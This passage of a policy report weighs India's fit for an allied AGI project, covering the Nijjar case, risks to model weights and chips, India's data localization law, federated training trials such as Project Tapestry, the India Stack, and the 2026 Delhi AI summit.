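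The Canadian case is much less clear. Gunmen shot Nijjar dead outside a Sikh temple in British Columbia on 18 June 2023. That September Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told Parliament there were "credible allegations" of a potential link to Indian agents. India called the accusations absurd, and the two countries expelled dozens of each other's diplomats. Four Indian citizens are in custody on murder charges. The court has set no trial date, and pre-trial hearings will run into early 2028, as Bhattacharyya reported in *Nijjar murder trial could begin in 2028*.

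Two developments in July 2026 helped India. American prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that Lawrence Bishnoi, a gangster held in an Indian prison since 2015, had ordered the killing of Hardeep Nijjar, according to The Pioneer's *US charges Lawrence Bishnoi, Goldy Brar over Hardeep Nijjar murder case* (2026). A deputy commissioner of the Canadian federal police said the force's investigation had found no evidence linking Indian officials to the murder and that India had cooperated, according to The Week's *Canada says no proof India was behind Nijjar killing, contradicting Trudeau* (2026).

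Other evidence suggests that an Indian official was involved. American prosecutors say that Yadav sent Gupta a video of Nijjar's body within hours of the killing, and that Gupta told the undercover officer Nijjar "was also the target", according to Hindustan Times' *Nijjar case trial unlikely to start till Aug*. Gupta's lawyer denies that his client had any part in the Canadian plot. The indictment of Bishnoi doesn't exclude a request from an official, and Canadian media had earlier reported that the police believed India used him to arrange the murder. Even if no official was involved, Bishnoi allegedly ran killings on another continent from an Indian jail.

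In December 2025 Canada's attorney general asked a court to keep some of the evidence in the Nijjar murder case secret, partly to protect Canada's international relations (The New Indian Express, *Canada moves to withhold evidence in Nijjar murder case*). Governments often make such requests when a foreign agency has shared information on condition that it stays out of court. If the Five Eyes countries hold such intelligence, their officials will judge India partly on material that India cannot answer in public.

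Under Forethought's design, Canada would be a founder but couldn't keep India out on its own. It might have more success invoking the good-standing rule against "aggressive action", since a state-directed killing would plainly count. On today's public evidence neither case would justify using the rule, because Gupta's conviction doesn't prove that the Indian government ordered the plot. Convicting Yadav would considerably strengthen the argument for using it, which gives New Delhi a further reason not to hand him over.

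The cases also make India's help with vetting engineers less valuable, because the United States would have to trust what Indian agencies said about, for example, a Sikh engineer whose family supported Khalistan. India could answer that its domestic agencies, not its external service, would do the vetting. American officials would still want to repeat the checks, which would use up much of the time saved.

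### Risks to weights and risks to chips

These objections concern different things that a project might share with India.

| Objection | Model weights | Chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Russian systems and technicians | a risk if the armed forces run the model on shared networks | little risk in a civilian data centre |
| Re-export by private companies | a risk only if a company holds the weights | happened in 2024, according to Bloomberg |
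| Intelligence officers acting abroad | pressure on staff who can reach the weights | little risk |
| Possible CAATSA sanctions | could block transfers to the defence ministry | could block sales to the defence ministry |

Smuggled hardware is easier to detect than stolen model weights. Bloomberg found the Dell servers because someone had declared them to customs, and a buyer needs thousands of chips, spare parts and a large building to make good use of them. A thief could send weights over a network without declaring anything, and would need only one copy. Losing its best model this way could end the project's lead, a far greater harm than the embarrassment of losing a few hundred servers from an Indian warehouse.

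The role Forethought proposes for non-founding members deals well with the more serious risk, that someone in India copies the model weights, because India wouldn't hold them. The right to buy frontier chips is harder to defend, since on the public record India's weakness is in controlling hardware. The project would need to track the chips it sold to India. Regular serial-number counts would be less intrusive than inspections of military bases, and chip buyers elsewhere could accept the same counts.

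### How far India's replies go

India says that its dependence on Russian weapons is inherited and shrinking. SIPRI's figures support the claim that it is shrinking. Many of India's tanks and fighters do go back to the Soviet relationship, but India chose to buy the S-400 in 2018, a year after Congress passed CAATSA, and is now considering buying more. It has good military reasons to do so, since the system appears to have worked. Those reasons will still apply in ten years, so a project that waited for India to give up Russian weapons would wait a very long time.

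Its second reply is that rivalry with China gives India and the United States the same interest in keeping technology away from Beijing. Successive American administrations accepted this when they did not sanction India under CAATSA. The argument is much weaker for Russia, which India regards as an old friend and which has grown closer to China since 2022. An Indian official might refuse to sell an American secret to China yet see less harm in a Russian adviser learning it. The reply also depends on how much Washington values India as a counterweight to China, and Grossman describes Trump as capricious towards India and friendlier to Pakistan.

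India can also point out that, after two decades of GSOMIA, no public case shows it leaking American military technology on a large scale. That is some evidence in its favor. But the Dell servers were American technology, though they were commercial goods and not military secrets, and India has had relatively few chances to lose anything comparable to a frontier model.

India can answer that last point only with a longer record of protecting secrets, which it cannot build unless others share secrets with it. CERT-In's experiments with Anthropic's Mythos are a cautious start, because the agency uses the model without holding the weights. The project could next give a small Indian team classified test results and check whether the results leak.

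## India's data localization rules and what they mean for joint training

Some Indian laws require private companies to be as cautious with data as CERT-In was in its tests of Mythos. Data localization rules require data, or a copy of it, to stay inside a country. An AI project using Indian payment or health records would have to plan its training around these rules.

### The rules in force

The strictest rule covers payments. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India, because it wanted to inspect the records without depending on a foreign company or court. The order applies to cards, digital wallets and UPI, India's instant payment system. The RBI explained in 2019 that a company may process a payment abroad if it deletes the foreign copy and returns the data to India within a day. In 2021 it barred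 American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers until they complied.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is much more permissive. It lets companies send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there, according to Mondaq's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Under India's DPDP Act* (2026). Stricter rules from other regulators, including the RBI's order, still apply. The Act has no separate category for sensitive data, as Mondaq's *India's New Privacy Law Is Here* points out, so a cancer diagnosis and a home address fall under the same general rules.

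Most of the Act is not yet in force. *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act And The DPDP Rules, 2025* (Kochar, 2026) describes three stages. The legal framework for a new regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect in November 2025. Registration opened a year later for "consent managers", firms that handle people's data permissions for them. The duties on consent, transfers and large data holders begin on 13 May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 let companies send health and financial data abroad if the recipient protects it equally well and either the person has consented or a contract requires the transfer.

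Two clauses in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) could affect an AI project. Rule 13 applies to "significant data fiduciaries", organizations that the government will designate because they hold large amounts of data or sensitive data. They must commission an audit every year, check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights, and keep inside India any personal data that the government specifies on the advice of a committee. As of September 2026, the government had not designated any.

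Rule 15 allows data transfers abroad but lets the government set conditions on making the data available to a foreign state or any body that a foreign state controls. These conditions might rarely affect a private company like OpenAI, but an AGI project run by governments would be the kind of recipient the clause describes.

Other rules cover particular sectors. Insurers must keep their policy and claims records in Indian data centres, telecom licences restrict sending subscribers' accounts abroad, and cloud companies that want government contracts must store government data in India. A public hospital that keeps its records on such a cloud could therefore face a stricter limit than a private one.

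### How the drafts softened

The first draft of the privacy law, written in 2018 by a committee led by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, would have required companies to keep a copy of all personal data in India. Data that the government classed as "critical" could not have left the country. The committee wanted Indian police to get evidence without waiting for foreign courts, and it hoped to limit foreign surveillance. It also expected local data to help India build an AI industry.

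A 2019 bill narrowed the copying requirement to sensitive data, such as health and financial records. The government withdrew that bill in 2022 after a parliamentary committee proposed 81 amendments. Its next draft would have allowed transfers only to approved countries, but the 2023 Act allows transfers to any country the government has not restricted.

Several groups had pushed for looser rules. Foreign technology companies and Indian start-ups objected to the cost of compliance, and the US government treated the drafts as a trade barrier. India's outsourcing industry also had reason to worry, because it processes other countries' data and would suffer if those countries copied the rule. The Act exempts much of that work from its main duties. An Indian site in a joint project could therefore process foreigners' data under a contract from abroad more easily than it could process Indians'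 data.

Rule 13 still lets the government require localization for particular companies and kinds of data. The government received 6,915 submissions on the draft rules, according to the Press Information Bureau, and kept this power. It could bring back the strict regime of 2018 for those companies and data without a new vote in Parliament.

### What Washington objects to

The US Trade Representative's annual reports on foreign trade barriers have criticised the payments order since 2019. They argue that it costs foreign firms more than Indian ones, because foreign firms rely on systems spread around the world, and that it makes fraud harder to detect. The cost argument is stronger. The RBI's permission to process payments abroad for a day answers part of the fraud complaint, though a company would still need its records in one place to detect patterns that develop over months.

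The joint statement of February 2026 on an interim trade agreement commits both governments to deal with discriminatory or burdensome practices in digital trade. It leaves the digital rules to a larger agreement and does not name the payments order or the privacy law. India has therefore promised to negotiate about such rules without promising to repeal any of them.

The 2019 US-Japan digital trade agreement suggests a compromise. It bars either country from requiring local storage of financial data as long as regulators have immediate and complete access to it. That would meet the RBI's stated purpose if the RBI trusted a foreign company to maintain that access during a political dispute.

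In 2023 the United States stopped supporting strong rules on free data flows in World Trade Organization talks, and in 2025 the Justice Department began restricting bulk transfers of Americans' health and financial data to China, Russia and a few other countries. The Indian Act similarly allows transfers by default, with a list of exceptions, so it is harder for American negotiators to object to than the payments order.

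### Four ways to train on Indian records

A joint project might want its model to understand medical consultations in Marathi and Tamil, and to recognise fraud in Indian payments. Public text won't be enough for smaller languages. Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, quotes someone who couldn't find a translation model that could give the Hindi word for a mushroom called *gein* in Ho, a language of eastern India.

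Before deciding where to train, the project would need a legal basis for using the records. Under the new law that usually means each person's consent, and a patient's consent to treatment does not cover AI training. The Act exempts research if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets prescribed standards. It is unclear whether building a commercial AGI counts as research. Penalties can reach 2.5 billion rupees, about $30 million, according to Mondaq's *DPDP Act And AI*, which also advises companies to check whether consent for data they collected earlier is still valid.

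The project could then train in four ways.

| Method | What leaves India | Main rule on transfers | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data abroad | the records themselves | RBI order forbids it for payments; Rule 15 may restrict it for health data from May 2027 | foreign agencies could read the records, and India could not get every copy back |
| Train inside India | the trained weights | none on the raw data, which stays | the weights could be stolen in India, or could repeat private records abroad |
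| Federated training | repeated model updates | unsettled, because updates might reveal personal data | the same two risks, with more sites to guard |
| Synthetic data | invented records | probably none, if nobody can identify a real person | errors, lost rare cases, and occasional copies of real records |

Copying data abroad is technically the simplest method, but it is clearly illegal for payment data, because a training run lasts far longer than the one day that the data may stay abroad. Health data from a private hospital could go abroad with proper consent, unless the government had either restricted the destination or both named the hospital as a significant data fiduciary and put its records on the protected list.

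A working paper written around the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi proposed the second method under the slogan "Visit, Don't Move", according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit*. An AI company would send its model to a secure computing site under local control, train it on the records there and take back the updated weights. The raw data would stay in the country.

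This solves India's problem but creates one for the project, because the weights would have to enter an Indian data centre. In Forethought's project, a non-founding member would never hold them. Some chips can encrypt what they are computing and prove to a distant owner which program they are running. In principle, this would prevent the Indian operator from reading the weights and the project from reading the records. But researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections, and the host of a data centre always has that access.

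Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* says that Indian companies and public bodies can run its Gemini model in Indian data centres. But Gemini, like the model OpenAI runs in India, is a commercial product, not a secret one.

Federated training extends the second method to many sites. A coordinator sends the current model to each site, which trains its copy on its own data for a while and sends back the new weights or only the changes. The coordinator combines these into a new shared model and repeats the cycle. An update is as large as the model, however much data the site used. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so sending it one way over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. Sites can compress their updates, but they would still merge them far less often than machines in one building do.

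Training over the internet works at a moderate scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on computers connected over the internet, and its benchmark scores approached those of models trained in the ordinary way at a similar scale. Those models included Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, and the comparisons were not fully controlled, according to the paper. This result doesn't show that the method would work for a frontier model.

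The US government uses federated training for its own secrets. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how the three American nuclear weapons laboratories continued training Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters while each kept its restricted data on site. They later moved the system to classified machines and used it on proprietary data. All three laboratories answer to one government, which controls the weights at every site. India and the United States would have no such common authority unless they created one.

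With synthetic data, an Indian team would train a generator on the real records and export only the synthetic ones. The project would not have to send its best weights to India. Nvidia's Jay Puri describes a general example in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, a set of 21 million fictional Indian personas based on public census data. But a generator trained on only ten cases of a rare disease may omit them or reproduce them almost exactly, and for a language with little text, the main model would learn the generator's mistakes.

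### Project Tapestry

India is already trying federated training with foreign partners. In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Project Tapestry to build open models across borders. BharatGen agreed in June to anchor India's part. Ajay Sood, the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser, endorsed the project in the AI Alliance's announcement, saying it lets nations "build frontier AI together" while keeping control of their data and models.

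BharatGen is a non-profit group of AI laboratories at nine institutes, led from IIT Bombay. According to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*, the IndiaAI Mission has given it 1,400 GPUs and a grant of about 10.6 billion rupees, which is a tenth of the mission's budget. BharatGen's largest model has 17 billion parameters. Mint reports that India's interest in home-grown models grew after 12 June, when Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. That order may be the export restriction that delayed India's access to Mythos.

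By 1 September, Project Tapestry had finished its first two trials, which used four sites in India, Australia and the United States. In one trial, BharatGen and Monash University in Australia jointly trained a model while keeping each side's data in its home country, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026).

The results were mixed. Halving the number of merges, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and received only a couple of updates from its partner. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) predicts this problem whenever institutions with different hardware train together. In a joint AGI project, India might well be the partner with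 less computing power, and American sites would have to wait for it or continue without it.

The trials also tested whether more training on culturally relevant text would adapt a model to a society. The training changed the model's answers on surveys of values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. Local data may therefore be worth less to a project than the data's owners hope, at least when it is used for this kind of training.

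Tapestry's privacy work is unfinished. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler, an IBM engineer on the project, named the risk that the shared model memorises private records as one of the hard problems. The project plans to study leaks through model updates and two standard defences. Differential privacy adds noise to the updates so that no single record has much influence, which usually lowers quality somewhat. Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the combined update, which hides little when there are two sites, because each can subtract its own contribution and see the other's.

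The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* lists four ways for a partner to contribute data. It can share the data openly, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, keep it local and share only model updates, or use it only in a private model of its own. India could choose a different option for each of public text, government archives, hospital records and payment data. The workshop also discussed reviewing each site's updates and reversing bad ones, which would help if a site used records without permission, though reversing one patient's influence would be much harder.

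Tapestry's openness limits how much it can show about an allied AGI project. Its partners want everyone to have the shared weights, so it doesn't matter that each site holds a copy. A joint AGI project with India would need federated training that both involves secrets and crosses borders. The American weapons laboratories have demonstrated federated training with secrets, and Tapestry has demonstrated it across borders. Tapestry will attempt a frontier-scale model in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if it finds enough computing power, data and money.

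### Where the data centres would stand

Localization alone is unlikely to block a joint project. Most of the text used to train a large model is not private records, and the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The payments order is strict, but it mostly covers amounts, dates and account details, which a general model needs least. Consultations in Indian languages would be more useful. Once the Act takes effect, the government will have wide discretion over whether they can be sent abroad, and could allow it if it had decided to join.

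The rules would more likely determine which work happened in India. The project could train its main model in the United States and send a smaller or older version to an Indian site. Indian teams would train that version on health records and use it to produce synthetic data for the main model. G42's planned supercomputer could host this work. India would have a useful role in the training without holding the most valuable weights.

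Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, would probably find the arrangement above inadequate. He told Shaastra that India must control "the data, the architecture, the training process, and the values embedded in post-training". The arrangement would give India control of the data and a share of control over the training process. India could ask for more while the project still needed its records. Its bargaining power would shrink with each training run, however, because India could stop new data from leaving but could not remove what a finished model had already learned.

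## Digital public infrastructure and India's standing in the Global South

India has far more experience running digital public infrastructure (DPI) than training large models. DPI consists of shared, nationwide public systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which companies and government offices build their own services. Other developing countries have adopted parts of India's version, called the India Stack, and Indian leaders point to it when they claim to speak for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

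### One loan, four systems

Suppose a tailor in Nagpur uses her phone to apply for a loan of 50,000 rupees (less than $600) to buy a second sewing machine. To prove her identity to the lender, she enters her 12-digit number from Aadhaar, the national identity system, agrees to a check, and lets the app scan her face. Software tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and Aadhaar compares her face with the one on record. Since September 2026 banks have been able to build this step into their own apps instead of using a separate one, according to The Indian Express' *UIDAI rolls out face authentication software to ease digital onboarding* (2026).

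The lender may also want her tax card or business registration. With her permission, DigiLocker, a government service for storing and sharing documents, supplies a digitally signed copy from the office that issued the original, so the lender doesn't have to judge whether a photograph of a card is genuine.

In India, a tailor who owns no property and has never borrowed can use her bank records to show a lender two years of steady income. The lender requests the records through an account aggregator, a company licensed to carry financial records between institutions. The aggregator shows her which accounts the lender wants to see, for what period and for what purpose. If she agrees, her bank encrypts the records and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them.

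If the lender approves the loan, it can pay her through UPI, India's instant payment system. UPI sends instructions to both banks, which debit the lender's account and credit hers within seconds. The payment app on her phone only sends and receives instructions, while the money stays in bank accounts. She can therefore keep her account at one bank, use another company's app, and take payments from customers who use different apps.

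| System | Its part in the loan | Who runs it | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | confirms who the applicant is | Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body | Parliament, through the Aadhaar Act, and UIDAI itself |
| DigiLocker | supplies signed documents | the electronics ministry | the electronics ministry |
| Account aggregators | carry bank records with her consent | private companies | Reserve Bank of India (RBI) |
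| UPI | moves the money | National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which the RBI and the Indian Banks' Association set up | NPCI, under the RBI's supervision |

Competing lenders, not these systems, decide whether the tailor gets her loan. But a lender that had to send an employee to her shop to check her identity and copy her papers might lose money on a loan this small.

UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said in September that Aadhaar handled about 100 million identity checks a day for more than 600 organisations (Panda, *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day*, 2026). The database covers 1.44 billion people, according to The Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026).

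UPI processed 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, up 21% from a year earlier, and connected 758 banks in October, according to Business Standard's *UPI volume grows 21% in November, value rises 18%* (2026). The average payment was about 1,260 rupees. In the first half of the year, UPI carried 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, according to RBI figures in Mint's *UPI transactions rise 21% to 24.72 billion in November* (2026). Indians use it to buy vegetables and pay tailors, while large transfers between companies and banks go through other systems.

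### The American and Chinese alternatives

An American applying for a similar loan would deal mostly with private companies. The lender would buy a report from a credit bureau, and a data company such as Plaid might fetch the applicant's bank records. The US government runs some payment systems, including FedNow, the instant service the Federal Reserve opened in 2023. But private companies own the card networks that carry much of Americans' everyday spending, and they set the fees.

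A Chinese borrower might apply for a loan in Alipay, whose parent company, Ant, already has a good deal of data on her spending. The app is private, but the state can reshape the business behind it. In 2020 regulators halted Ant's share sale and then made the company restructure its lending.

In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier, a fellow at the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, argues that the India Stack is a state-built alternative to systems that make people hand their data to a single company or government platform to get services. That describes the account aggregators and UPI well, but Aadhaar is a single government platform that holds the fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of nearly every Indian adult. India's model differs from China's mostly because of its law and courts. In 2017 India's Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental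 right, which limited what the government could do with Aadhaar and led to the data protection law of 2023.

Xavier also gives reasons to doubt how firmly those limits hold. India is consistently among the countries that shut down the internet most often, and its rules for technology platforms have in several respects favoured government access to data over privacy.

### Criticism of Aadhaar and UPI

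The most serious complaint about Aadhaar is that it can keep people from help they are entitled to. Atmakuri (2026), in *India's AI Middle Path Offers Lessons for Australia and New Zealand*, recommends India's public approach to other countries but warns that failed biometric checks have excluded people from welfare. Years of manual work can wear down fingerprints, so the people most likely to fail a fingerprint check include some of those who most need subsidised food. At Aadhaar's scale, if even 1% of checks wrongly failed, there would be a million failures a day.

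Face recognition gives people a second way to prove their identity. It helps only if the shop or office offers it and staff know what to do when both methods fail.

Atmakuri also worries that a central store of identity data invites surveillance, and that people have little recourse when the system makes a mistake or leaks. UIDAI replies that it gives people control. Since January it has signed up 300 organisations, including hotels and hospitals, that can verify an identity offline and see less of a person's data, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar offline verification expands as biometric security use grows* (2026). People can also use the Aadhaar app to lock their fingerprint, face and iris data so that nobody can use it for an identity check, and they have locked or unlocked this data 46 million times.

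These protections are real, but the app has been downloaded only about 75 million times, roughly once for every 19 people in the database. Someone whose fingerprints won't scan at the ration shop may not own a smartphone. Locking biometrics guards against thieves and careless companies, but critics of surveillance worry mainly about the government.

UIDAI is also spreading the work of checking identities. According to The Indian Express, Mishra described a model in which a bank runs the check on its own server and is responsible for securing it, so that a breach there would not reach UIDAI's central systems. This protects the database, which he said faces hundreds of attacks a day, but customers of a bank with poor security could still be exposed.

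UPI has a different problem, which is that two American-owned apps handle most of its payments. In October 2026 Walmart's PhonePe had 45.1% of them and Alphabet's Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). NPCI announced in 2020 that no app could have more than 30%. It has extended the deadline for complying twice, to 31 December 2026, and will probably extend it again. An app over the limit would have to stop taking new customers, but existing customers could keep paying through it.

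The cap is difficult to enforce partly because merchants have paid nothing to accept UPI since January 2020, so a small payment app earns no fees to spend on attracting users. NPCI planned to introduce a 0.4% fee in October on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, then postponed it. CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the fee would also bring money to the two market leaders, so it might not make the market more competitive.

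Politicians object to the companies' foreign ownership as well as their market concentration. Randeep Surjewala of the opposition Congress party said the government should have charged the dominant foreign companies $50–100 million a year to take part, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026). PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, answers that his company keeps nobody out, since about 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and any rival can sign them up. The two companies' combined share fell from 85.1% to 77% in two years, which slightly supports his claim. His co-founder adds that users can easily switch apps. This is true, but if PhonePe failed on a busy festival evening, nearly half of UPI's payments would depend on how fast people switched.

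UPI, India's digital payments system, is an encouraging example for an AGI project because American companies do very well on it even though India controls it. The National Payments Corporation of India writes the rules and can cap the companies' market share or change their fees, and they have stayed.

### What other countries have taken

Rediff's *UPI Transactions Moderate In November After Festive Season High* (2026) lists 11 foreign countries where shops now accept UPI: Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, France, Mauritius, Nepal, Bhutan, Qatar, Sri Lanka, Cambodia, Greece and, most recently, Uzbekistan. This is a modest export, because it mostly lets Indian travellers pay as they would at home and doesn't give local people a new payment system. None of the 11 countries is in Latin America or on the African mainland.

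Identity software has spread further in poorer countries. The International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, with funding from the Gates Foundation and others, developed the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), which lets a government build a system like Aadhaar without buying proprietary software. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia are among the countries that have used it for national identity programmes. Each government runs its own system and keeps its own data, so India gains goodwill and contacts but no control over the systems.

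India gained international approval for the approach when it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023. The G20 leaders, including those of the United States and China, welcomed a voluntary framework for DPI, and India set up an online repository where countries can share designs. Since then it has signed agreements on the India Stack with Brazil, Singapore and several African countries, according to Xavier. India also trains thousands of foreign officials, some of them in AI, cybersecurity and DPI.

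China started before India in much of the Global South, where it supplies telecom networks, payment systems and "smart city" equipment. India's software is cheaper and easier to inspect, but MOSIP, an identity platform, is no substitute for a mobile network. Governments that adopt a free payment system also have to decide who will pay for it once donors leave, a question India hasn't settled for its own system.

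### Public AI and the Delhi declaration

India is trying to treat AI the same way. The government rents out computing power cheaply through the IndiaAI Mission and publishes datasets and models on its AIKosh platform, so that a start-up can build a farming or health service without assembling everything itself. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, reports a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, up from 38,000 early in the year.

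India's approach to digital public infrastructure is much better suited to spreading AI than to building AGI. A payment system like UPI costs little per transaction and becomes more useful as more people join, whereas a GPU that one start-up is using is unavailable to others. Public infrastructure also works best when the hard part is getting everyone to use the same standard, but frontier AI's main obstacle is the cost of the training run.

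India brought this approach to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the first in a developing country. About 600,000 people attended. The earlier summits had concentrated on the dangers of advanced models, but India wanted to discuss how poorer countries could use them. Singh and colleagues counted 15 mentions of AI safety in the Bletchley declaration and none in Delhi's.

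India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration and a list of those who endorsed it. The text recognises the importance of affordable access to AI, and then "takes note" of several new initiatives:

- a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to basic resources such as computing power;
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked, for other countries to copy;
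- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and benchmarks for testing AI;
- a network of scientific institutions that use AI.

Taking note commits a government to very little, and the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the diffusion charter itself. Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam, separately committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them better in underrepresented languages.

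The Impact Commons is the initiative most like DPI, because it is meant to save governments from solving the same problem repeatedly. One entry describes Adalat AI, which Indian courts use. African courts are now trying it, partly because they share India's common-law tradition and partly because the tool needs little equipment. Singh and colleagues warn that such collections decay without staff and steady funding, and want this one to record failures too.

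The list of endorsers is the summit's main diplomatic success. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, have endorsed the declaration. It had 88 endorsers when the government announced it on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris, both endorsed this one, as did China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The declaration imposes no obligations, which makes it easier to sign, but the Paris statement that the United States rejected wasn't binding either.

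The list of endorsers is weaker where India most needs support. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. Kenya, Ethiopia and Egypt endorsed it, but Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, did not. Vietnam, Argentina and, less surprisingly, Pakistan are also missing. A missing name doesn't prove that a government objected, since some may not have sent anyone with authority to sign. Still, the list suggests that India was better at bringing rich countries to a summit about the Global South than at bringing African ones.

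### A rival to a US-led project, or a way to share it

The United States made its own offer in Delhi. Kratsios (2026), the White House's science and technology adviser, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that no country could build every part of AI by itself, and that it was sensible to adopt the best technology available, meaning America's. He announced new AI programmes at four American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and at a new World Bank fund, to help poorer countries pay for it. The Peace Corps would send volunteers with technical skills to help run it, through a new initiative called the Tech Prosperity Corps. Kratsios also said that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI.

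He promised that countries would own what American companies built for them, and he called this strategic autonomy, India's own term. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the American programme as helping partners build "sovereign" systems on US chips, cloud services and models. The partner would keep its sensitive data at home but would still depend on American companies for new chips and better models.

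India and the United States are competing to interest the same governments in their approaches. A health ministry in East Africa could buy a complete American package, or run an open model on rented computers and connect it to its own identity system. The two approaches are compatible, since a public identity system works equally well with an American model, just as UPI works with Google Pay.

DPI could be most useful to an allied AGI project once the project had dividends to distribute. Forethought's design gives 10% of the equity free to countries in good standing. Ethiopia would receive about 0.1% of the total equity, worth roughly $1 billion if the project were valued at the cost of a $1 trillion training run. The dividends would go to the government, which would need a reliable list of its people and a cheap way to pay each of them if it wanted to pass the money on. India already pays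 many welfare benefits into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar numbers, so it could show other governments how to set up such a system.

India could also show other countries what goes wrong with digital identity systems. If a farmer lost her subsidised grain because a machine couldn't read her fingerprints, the same fault could later cost her a share of the profits from AGI, which by then might be most of her income. A project that used such systems would need a way for people to prove their identity without a machine.

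DPI would do less to give people access to the AI itself. A farmer with an identity number still needs a phone, a connection, electricity and a model that understands her language. The project could also deal with each government directly, as Kratsios proposes. India could offer training and software, but it has no authority to commit Ethiopia or Morocco to anything.

### Who speaks for the Global South

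India's claim to represent poorer countries rests on more than one summit. According to Xavier, India remains committed to international institutions, unlike the United States, and has no history of making aid conditional on adopting its model of government, unlike Europe. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that India was the country that "most confidently" rejects the idea of AI as a race between America and China.

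But Xavier doubts that India can lead alone, even within the Global South. He finds that India takes part reluctantly in technology negotiations at the UN and sometimes opposes them. It has at times sided with China and Russia there, and it prefers to set up its own clubs, such as the International Solar Alliance.

Other developing countries are also writing their own rules. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting obligations on AI providers that are among the most demanding Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found outside the United States and China in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. India's summit asked governments only for voluntary action, so Kenyan officials who want binding duties on companies such as OpenAI may not want India to negotiate for them.

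India's interests also diverge from those of Brazil and Indonesia on chips. Exporters now need an American licence to send advanced chips to those two countries, but not to India. If India argued for looser chip controls, it would be asking for access it already has, and Washington might well ask what India would give in return.

India is therefore better placed to speak about the Global South's problems than to commit its members to an agreement. That could still help an allied project. The nine founding countries in Forethought's design have about 9% of the world's people, and adding India would triple that share. Support from India, a former leader of the Non-Aligned Movement, would also be useful to an American president trying to persuade the world to accept limits on training AI.

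It is harder to judge whether India would keep that influence after joining. The only test so far came when India signed Pax Silica during the same summit, and it lost no visible support. China and Russia still endorsed the declaration, the number of endorsers rose after the announcement, and BRICS leaders came to New Delhi seven months later. But this was a mild test, because Pax Silica restricts nobody outside it. An AGI project that forbade other countries to train large models and cut off trade with those that did not comply would look much more like the nuclear order that India spent decades criticising as unfair. A government in Africa or Latin America that disliked the ban could reasonably accuse India of helping to impose it.

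India could limit the damage by winning concessions for other countries before signing. For example, it could ask the project to double the free equity from 10% to 20% by selling less to later investors. Ethiopia would get about $1 billion more in shares. India would gain more than any other country except perhaps China, with its free stake rising from about 1% to about 2%. The founders would keep their 67%, but the project would have up to $100 billion less in shares to sell, so Washington would have a good reason to refuse.

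India could also ask for guaranteed access to the models for every country in good standing, at prices linked to its income. India would benefit too, and poorer governments could see the gain without trusting India's motives. India would have the most leverage to make these demands before it joined, because afterward the project would already have the legitimacy that India's membership brought.

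## The 2025 dispute over tariffs, Russian oil and visas

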